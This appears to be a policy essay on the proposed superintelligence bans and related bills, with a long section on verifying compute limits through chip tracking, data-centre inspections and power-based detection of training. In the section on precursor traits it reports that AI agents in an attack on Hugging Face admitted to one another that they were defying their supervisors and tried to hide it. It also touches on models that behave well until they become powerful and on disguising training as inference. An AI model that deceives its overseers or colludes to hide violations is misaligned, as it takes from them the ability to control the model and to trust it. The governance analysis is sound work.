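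Some legislators now want to ban AI that builds its own successors. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a bill in September with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar's proposed "skinny bill" has the same target. Even Arvind Narayanan, who thinks superintelligence is a confused idea, wrote on Substack that a closed loop of self-improvement is arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, superintelligence or harm. He separates several things that people tend to conflate: delegating a task to AI, automating it, automating the whole process, and faster progress as a result. He expects humans to remain a bottleneck even when AI does every well-specified task, and he thinks that bottleneck keeps people in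 control.

A process rule would have to state how much human involvement is enough. Otherwise, a company could comply by employing someone to approve every step without reading it. The bill for the American ban does not solve this problem. According to Reason, it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

Since these definitions fail in different ways, a drafter can combine them so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Computation is a good trigger for reporting and inspection, because inspectors can measure it early and cheaply. A capability test can then decide whether a particular model is illegal. Intent is most useful at sentencing, to distinguish a company that planned to break the law from one that misjudged a training run. A bill that relied on only one of these definitions would either apply too late or outlaw things its drafters never meant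 to ban.

### How the American wording changed

The summary of 3 September used the phrase "match or exceed", but the test that Stan reports from the text of 23 September is beating humans in most domains. This change could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a regulator lists 20 domains, and a model equals human professionals in 12, beats them in 5 and does worse in 3. The early wording would almost certainly ban the model, but the later wording would allow it because it beats the professionals in only a quarter of the domains.

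The threshold of 10^25 operations applies only to the temporary pause, not to the definition of superintelligence, so a company that trained a superintelligent system with fewer operations would still break the law. A company that wanted to train a mediocre model above the threshold would only have to wait for the new department and its rules.

The later text has a narrower main definition, but its list of precursor traits makes it very broad. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of the six listed precursors. Besides automating AI research, these include getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. The sponsors' explanations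 leave some doubt about how strict they mean to be. According to Stan, their section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign. Under the early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could repair a model and keep it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed another definition in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, exceeds human cognitive performance across domains, and could modify itself to get round human control. It separately defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar figure. The Energy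 Secretary could propose a different definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it.

S. 2938 would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it would not ban superintelligence. A company that deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A vague definition does little damage here because it only determines what officials study. In a criminal statute, whether a defendant went to prison could depend on what "superhuman" or "potential" meant. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews the terms in use and is a good place to compare alternatives.

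### The definitions applied to a current model

A hypothetical model that combines two reported test results makes the differences easier to see. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The Remote Labor Index instead tests models on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of these projects at least as well as a human professional. The hypothetical model has both results, and its developer used slightly more than 10^26 operations to train it. That number is plausible for a frontier model in late 2026, although companies seldom publish it.

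| Definition | Does it cover the model? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | Probably | Permanent ban |
| Sanders-Casar text, 23 September: superintelligence | Probably not, if the comparison is with professionals | Legal under this clause |
| Sanders-Casar text: precursor traits | Very probably | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Sanders-Casar text: 10^25 operations | Yes | Pause until the department has staff and rules |
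| S. 2938: superintelligence | Probably not | No ban in any case |
| S. 2938: 10^26 operations | Yes | Compulsory testing programme |
| British draft: defeating the state | No evidence that it could | Legal, but using it to automate AI research would not be |
| MIRI draft treaty: 10^24 operations | Yes | Nobody may train it |
| Aguirre's cap: 10^27 operations | No | Licensing and liability |
| A ban on trying to build superintelligence | Depends on the developer's plans | Legal for one company and illegal for another |

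The early summary probably covers the model because it equals or beats people at mathematics, programming and two-fifths of a varied set of professional projects, which most readers would call a broad range. The later text requires the model to be better than humans in most domains. It equalled or beat the professional on 41.3% of the projects, which is less than half, and the share on which it was better must be lower still. Its nearly perfect mathematics score makes little difference, since mathematics is one domain, or at most a few.

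The answer changes if "human" means an ordinary adult. Most adults could not complete a typical freelance design or animation project, so a model that failed to satisfy a professional's client could easily do better than they would. A judge would have to choose the comparison group, and that choice could determine whether the model is legal. Drafters can avoid this by naming the comparison group and listing the domains in the bill.

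Current models are more likely to fall under the precursor list. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Reason cites an estimate by the testing group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but they would have more trouble denying that a model that does a quarter of the work can automate some of it. Current models would probably also meet the criterion of deceiving humans. During the July attack on Hugging Face, Axios reports, OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that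 they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it.

So the bill's main definition would probably leave this model legal, but its list of precursors would ban it. Legislators who want to stop only future systems could rewrite the research trait to cover only a model that completes a whole cycle of AI development without human decisions. That would be close to Narayanan's closed loop, and he notes that the highest level of automation in a chart published by Anthropic still stood at zero. The narrower wording is risky, though, because a share that rose from 1% to 26% in five months could pass a legal limit between inspections. Supporters who want a wide safety margin have a reason to ban present-day models, but they should then tell voters that the bill does so.

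### Permanent and conditional bans

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposed the American bill on the day its sponsors announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that the country might need a temporary pause, even for several years, and an agency to regulate AI. He objected to a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI. He thought it too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind", and he called it naive about the complications of benchmarking AI, which authoritarians could exploit. He also complained that the bill neglected the harm AI does now.

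Marcus was judging the broader "match or exceed" wording, because the full text was not yet public. The later text partly answers his complaint about breadth, but the ban is still permanent. Legally, this means only that it has no expiry date, since Congress can repeal any statute. In practice, permanence affects who can end the ban and what they must be shown. A company that had solved alignment would need Congress to repeal the ban, which takes a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature.

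Marcus prefers a passage that Aguirre posted on X. It would let companies keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems that are "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could develop systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a reason to work on safety. A breakthrough in alignment could be worth a fortune to a laboratory under this conditional ban, but would bring it no commercial gain under a permanent one.

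This is a good argument, but it depends on companies believing that they can meet the standard, and the passage does not set one. An authority could claim "high assurance" whether it accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction or insisted on one in a million. The authority's independence matters just as much. A president who believes that whoever gets superintelligence first will win could fill the authority with people who agree. Passing an act of Congress is slow and public, so it is harder for one company to obtain one quietly. The slowness is also an advantage for supporters of a permanent ban.

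The two designs can be combined. An expert authority could publish a finding that a particular kind of system is safe enough, and the ban would end only if Congress voted to accept the finding. S. 2938 already uses this arrangement for a less important matter, its definition of an advanced system. Companies would keep their incentive, and a captured authority could not end the ban by itself. But a divided Congress might ignore a sound finding for years.

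### Exit conditions

Several proposals tie the end of a halt to a period of time or a political decision. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes that letter in support of a moratorium on new data centres. As introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the moratorium would continue until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. S. 2938 has the opposite default, because its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. When legislators struggle to agree about AI, the default will often decide whether a measure continues.

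The Sanders-Casar pause would end once the new department had its staff and rules, and both could happen without any progress on alignment. A president who disliked the pause could appoint staff quickly and approve weak rules. A president who supported it, or a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary, could extend it indefinitely. Congress could partly fix this by setting a deadline for the rules and listing what they must contain.

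The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes safety a condition for lifting the prohibition, but the scientific consensus it requires would be hard to identify. A company could claim consensus by citing the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, even though many of those optimists also saw a real chance of disaster. To be usable, the condition would have to specify which experts must agree, on what question, and what level of risk they must rule out.

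Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until AI development could proceed without the dangers that prompted it, which include extinction, misuse and conflict between states. Their treaty sets no end date. Either the United States or China could veto any Executive Council decision to relax the limits, and either could leave on 12 months' notice, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The halt could therefore continue after the danger had passed because one government found it convenient, or it could end while the danger was still far from over.

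A more basic criticism is that there is no workable way to lift the ban. Researchers would want to study a superintelligent system to show that it is safe, but the ban forbids that. They could study weaker systems, but Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems capable of taking power. If they are right, even thousands of successful experiments below the limit would prove very little about a system above it. A conditional ban would then be permanent in practice. Since no company would spend heavily on a test it could not pass, Marcus's incentive would also disappear.

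Supporters of a ban have two replies. The first is that engineers sometimes certify things they have never built. They can calculate how a new bridge will carry its load, for example, because they understand the materials. Alignment researchers might come to understand neural networks well enough to predict how a model will behave before anyone trains it. A regulator could test this by asking for written predictions about a model slightly above the limit, allowing one closely supervised training run, and comparing the results with the predictions. A series of accurate predictions would justify raising the limit again, and a serious miss would stop the process. This would give companies and officials a definite goal, though some risk would remain, because a model might behave well at every step until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

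The other reply is that a ban may be right even if it can never be lifted, because nobody should build superintelligence unless someone learns how to do it safely. This is partly a judgement about values. A permanent ban would be a small loss to someone who could accept a future with only today's kind of AI, but a large one to someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing or who doubts that the danger was so great. A bill should state whether the ban is meant to be permanent if the condition is never met, because some supporters want a permanent ban and others would be dismayed by it.

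### Overhang

Ending a halt can be dangerous if an overhang has built up, meaning a stock of chips or methods that companies could not use for large training runs during the halt. Once they can use it, AI ability could jump suddenly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year the number of AI chips doubles and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. Each year of the halt would then multiply what a developer could do in one training run by four.

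1. A law caps training at the size of today's largest run, but factories go on making chips and researchers go on publishing.
2. After four years there are 16 times as many chips, and each operation achieves 16 times as much.
3. The government lifts the cap all at once.
4. A company can now attempt a run with 256 times the effective computing power of the last one that anyone was allowed to make.

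Without the halt, companies would have reached the same point after the same four years, in yearly steps of about fourfold. The halt removes the intermediate models, in which researchers might have noticed a problem while it was still small, but it does not make the final system any more powerful. People who cite overhang against any pause sometimes forget that the four years also have value if alignment researchers use them well. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models compared with a series of new ones.

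Several things would make the jump smaller. One is a short halt, since at the rates above, six months would only double the size of the next step. This favours a brief pause late in development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to a long early one. Investors might also buy fewer chips if companies could not use them to train better models. They would still buy some, because companies need chips to run existing models, and most of those chips could be switched to training later. Algorithms might also improve more slowly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that researchers need fast-growing computing power to discover better methods. If that is true, a cap on large experiments would slow research even if the law did not mention research.

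Limits on chips and on research each remove part of the overhang. In the example, freezing the stock of chips would reduce the jump from 256 times to 16, and so would freezing algorithms while the stock of chips grew. Freezing both would eliminate the jump. The data-centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would restrict chips indirectly, since it covers upgrades as well as new construction, but it would apply only in the United States and would not restrict research. MIRI's draft treaty would slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but its monitoring of large clusters would not by itself stop the number of chips from growing.

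A limit on chips alone looks less safe now that AI does some of the research. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with both computing power and human labour held fixed. This requires models to take over more research tasks and also to get more research out of each unit of computation on the tasks they already do, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. He found that capability was probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency was so close to the required rate that it could fall on either side.

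His figure is based on recent trends, from a period when companies were free to train larger models, so it does not estimate the chance of a runaway advance during a ban. A cap on training would slow the growth in capability, and he says faster gains in efficiency could not make up for that. But a government that froze chip numbers without restricting training or automated research would face a roughly even chance of a runaway advance.

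How quickly the cap is lifted matters as much as the limits during the halt. A regulator could multiply the cap by four every six months instead of removing it in a day. Four such increases would release the whole 256-fold overhang in two years, and the regulator could study a new model at each stage and stop if one behaved badly. A drafter can write this schedule into the law from the start, but it is harder to write into a treaty that members may leave. A country that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would be free of any schedule after 12 months, and could then use all the chips on its territory at once unless the other members had secured them.

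## Checking chips and large training runs

A cap on training is useful only if other parties can find out when someone exceeds it. Almost every plan for verifying compliance with limits on AI starts with chips.

Chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and finished models, which are files that anyone with access can copy. Each H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 150 megawatts (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026). Few companies can make the parts. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

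Monitoring chips works much better for checking large training runs than for checking research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares AI research with past weapons programmes and finds that AI research is harder to detect, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

### What sixteen chips can do

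The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It also has an exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which is compatible with these limits only if 16 chips are too slow to do much harm.

The H100's peak speed, about 10^15 operations a second, is for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips run below their peak speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume half the peak, but they also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast. These two adjustments cancel out, so 10^15 useful operations a second is a fair but slightly generous figure. At that rate, sixteen chips together perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They perform 10^22 operations in 625,000 seconds, about a week, and 10^24 in about two years. With 16-bit arithmetic, both times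 would double.

A single exempt cluster therefore poses little threat to the main ban, but it poses a greater threat to the draft's limit of 10^23 operations on post-training. The same 16 chips would reach that limit in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. They estimate that by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, many with weights that anyone can download. They use the other two limits to explain their choice of 16 chips and don't do the calculation for this one. They do mention that the exemption might have to be lowered to eight chips, which would double the time to about twenty weeks.

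Several small clusters working together are a harder problem. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that linked clusters, each within the 16-chip limit, could jointly pass 10^24 operations. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft. The draft already makes such a project illegal, since it counts chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find the separate clusters and show that they were working together. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that a dispersed run is harder to shut down, though they think export controls stay relevant.

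Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory of exempt clusters as well as their speed, and encouraging whistleblowers. A dispersed training run still needs many chips, which someone has to buy. The draft asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor small sales, which looks too weak if small clusters can add up to a large one.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Millions of chips would already be in use when a treaty took effect. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory expect investigators to trace much of the rest, which would leave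 about a million chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns chips doesn't always show where they are. Epoch has identified sites that hold 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellite images can help find these, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusual for a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 has no distinctive features visible from outside.

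The table lists these findings alongside how long a cluster of each size would take to break MIRI's training ban, and the date by which Scher and colleagues hope to have clusters of that size registered.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Target for registration | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High; concealment is difficult |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Good, unless the owner hides it |
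| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Poor |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Very poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very poor |

The targets follow the running times closely, so authorities would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first complete an illegal run. But the treaty's text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, and the two-year target for the smallest ones appears only in an appendix.

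The smallest site that satellites reliably find has more than 600 times as many chips as MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities, and it could break the ban in little over a day. Satellites would be far more useful for enforcing Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach. This is an advantage of a high limit. Enforcing a low one would require sales records, inspections and informants to find small sites.

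A government that deliberately hides a facility is harder to catch than a careless company. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range would exceed even Aguirre's cap in four months. They warn that their figure for unhidden sites comes from one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

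Teague and colleagues examined the suggestion that chips could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would be a severe obstacle because technicians cannot easily reach a sealed underwater capsule. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would be more likely to use underground or disguised sites on land. For underwater sites, they find that satellites are most useful during construction and maintenance.

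Scher and colleagues think that large secret facilities probably do not exist yet, but that states may build them as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power. Governments therefore have reason to start looking before they sign an agreement, because intelligence agencies that record current construction would have a baseline for judging later declarations.

### Tracking new chips

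If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less useful as its chips wore out or fell behind newer ones. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Governments would give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of verification is feasible today, because so few plants can make the chips and nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret. China's growing domestic industry makes it somewhat harder, since inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's.

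The record of American export controls is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the width of that range shows how hard smuggled chips are to count. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes active smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

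Smuggling under export controls is only a partial guide to what would happen under a treaty. At present, the exporting country does nearly all the policing, and China has no duty to help. A treaty would oblige Chinese officials to search their own country and let others check the results. But if the Chinese government decided to cheat, it could use the same smugglers and front companies.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would test some of the tracking methods. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* would accept audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American owners who keep secure control of their chips, or "ping-based" location checks.

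In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the authenticated reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within two thousandths proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays too. The method doesn't reveal an exact address. GPS would work less well because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to penetrate data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Dorsey (2026) mentions in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that researchers have already demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s.

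The industry has been less positive in public than in private. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

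The more serious doubts concern security and cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. In 1994, a researcher found a flaw that let others use the same access. Supporters reply that the new bill is much more limited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other feature that hinders the chip.

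Transformer cites research suggesting that the software update for location verification could cost less than a million dollars. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the cost of verification feasible but "non-trivial", which is more realistic for a full system with its own servers and physical inspections. CSET thinks location checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government requires one.

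A House committee approved the bill in March. In July, unnamed sources said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November, the bill was still under consideration there. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling.

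Both measures would be useful preparation for a treaty, but neither would be enough. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so it would give China no information about the millions of chips inside the United States. It also checks only where a chip is, so it would not detect a chip being used to train a forbidden model inside its approved building.

### Inspecting data centres

Under MIRI's draft, owners would keep their chips but have to let inspectors in. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

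Without such moves, inspectors would have too many places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about enough to power 100 H100s. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At that ratio, the larger data centres would need at most about 2,700 inspectors, but covering all of them would take up to 60,000. The true number would be lower, since many of these buildings contain no AI chips.

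The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that inspection is possible on a fairly large scale. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors posted outside former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them.

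These inspectors could look for physical signs, since uranium gives off radiation and a missile needs a large truck. A data centre inspector can count chips, seal racks and read power meters, but a chip that is training a forbidden model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. Chemical inspectors face a more similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. But they can at least take samples, whereas a training run produces only files. AI inspectors have one advantage over both groups, because nearly all the material they need to track comes from a few factories.

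Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections for undeclared sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and other countries could watch the site and search departing vehicles during that time. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year.

The chemical treaty gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. MIRI's draft also requires consensus on the Executive Council, which is a serious weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret facility. The veto would itself be suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other parties can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do with nuclear inspections. But they still would not know how many chips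 were inside. A drafter could avoid the problem by denying the inspected country a vote.

Inspections would also expose developers' secrets. A developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to disclose all its training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, and the developer could supervise and log their access. Another clause weakens these protections by requiring the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Chinese intelligence could therefore obtain an American company's methods, and American intelligence could obtain a Chinese company's.

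Stolen methods would be worth less during a halt, when nobody could legally use them in a large run. They would still help a state that had a hidden data centre or planned to leave the treaty. Baker and colleagues propose a safer arrangement, in which small clusters physically guarded by both sides would analyse the confidential data and report only whether the owner's declaration was true. Engineers have yet to build such a system to the necessary standard. Until they do, a government has to decide how much to reveal in return for seeing inside its rival's data centres.

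### Telling training from inference

A treaty that lets people keep using existing models needs a way to verify that chips are only running them. During training, chips repeatedly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the weights consistent. Running a finished model takes much less communication. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would still let them run models but make large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues say this works with the algorithms of 2025. Distributed training aims to reduce this need for communication, which is one reason their draft treaty would ban research on it.

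Inspectors can also check the operator's account of what the chips did:

1. The operator declares each job, with its code, its data and saved copies of the weights.
2. Inspectors pick some stretches of the work at random and repeat them on computers they trust. If the declaration is true, the results should match.
3. They add up the computation in all the declared jobs.
4. They compare this total with an independent estimate of what the chips did, using measurements such as power consumption. A gap suggests undeclared work.

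Enforcing a low limit would require a very precise comparison. If the inspectors' estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s is wrong by 1%, the error is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. The same error would matter much less under Aguirre's cap, because 1,000 chips would take over 30 years to reach 10^27.

Power readings may also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector they had strengthened against the other methods caught at least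 99% of the disguised training.

This is a good result, partly because earlier work had mostly assumed that operators would cooperate. But it comes from one chip in a laboratory, and even a 3% error rate on readings from honest operators would produce about 30 false alarms in a thousand checks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules and found that they classified five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of cases, because the work followed the same power pattern as training. Power readings are therefore a good way to choose which jobs to inspect more closely, but they are weak evidence that a country has broken a treaty.

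Inference has become a separate problem for inspectors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that just running existing models did not obviously seem to advance superintelligence much. That is no longer a safe assumption, since AI now does a large share of the research at Anthropic. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model answering customers from one designing its successor. Slow connections and power meters would not help, because both uses are inference. Inspectors might have to read the model's output, which would expose far more private information.

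### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the RAND research institute, give the most detailed account of how these methods could support one another. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance by itself, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record traces of a chip's activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
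| Network taps | Intercept data between chips and compare it with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate total computation, so that inspectors can check declared work against it | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
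| Interviews | Reveal inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The three layers that rely on people are nearly ready. The other three can probably be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also studied only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their cautious optimism therefore applies to a treaty with a high limit, and their study does not show that anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips.

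Koopmanschap and Barten found similar gaps when they compared eight sets of proposals, including the 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Harack and colleagues would combine on-site inspectors, cameras, devices inside and outside the chips, factory inspections and a register of chip locations. Across all eight sets, they found more attention to controlling known sites than to finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the permitted cluster size shrinks.

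Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. These mechanisms include meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the new features. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, around or after the dates by which many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues hope to save time by retrofitting existing chips, which they think might take one or two years once inspectors know where the chips are.

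Ansari argues that devices need not resist every attack by a hostile government, as long as an attack leaves marks that inspectors will find. IAEA seals already work this way. This lower standard would make the engineering easier, but inspectors would have to check the devices regularly in person.

A treaty could start before the hardware was ready. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first work inside data centres, and any chips whose use they could not verify would have to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for known sites. A shutdown would not reach hidden sites, and it could interrupt the legal AI services that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

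This is partly why specialists who agree about the tools can disagree about whether verification is feasible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even if it is needed very soon, provided governments have the political will and monitored countries take part. Baker and colleagues want verification that protects secrets and lets permitted work continue, so they put more weight on technology that does not exist yet. A government could start with present methods if it would accept both foreign inspectors and idle data centres; otherwise it needs to pay for trials now, including attempts by skilled attackers to defeat the equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the tools would also serve domestic regulation, so the money would not be wasted if no treaty followed.

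## Keeping limits effective as algorithms improve

Even perfect inspection would only show that nobody had trained a model above the limit. Because algorithms keep improving, a limit that prevents a dangerous system today may allow the same system in a few years. Drafters have to decide who lowers the limit, how quickly, and whether to slow the research that makes lowering it necessary.

### How long a threshold lasts

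The best-known measurement is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), where Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation language models needed for a given performance about every 8.4 months. Their estimate covers pre-training, the main stage of training, and later writers usually round it to a threefold reduction each year.

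If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). MIRI's draft treaty bans training at 10^24 operations and requires no report below 10^22. A capability that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 after those 4.2 years, and an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could complete the training in about a week instead of two years.

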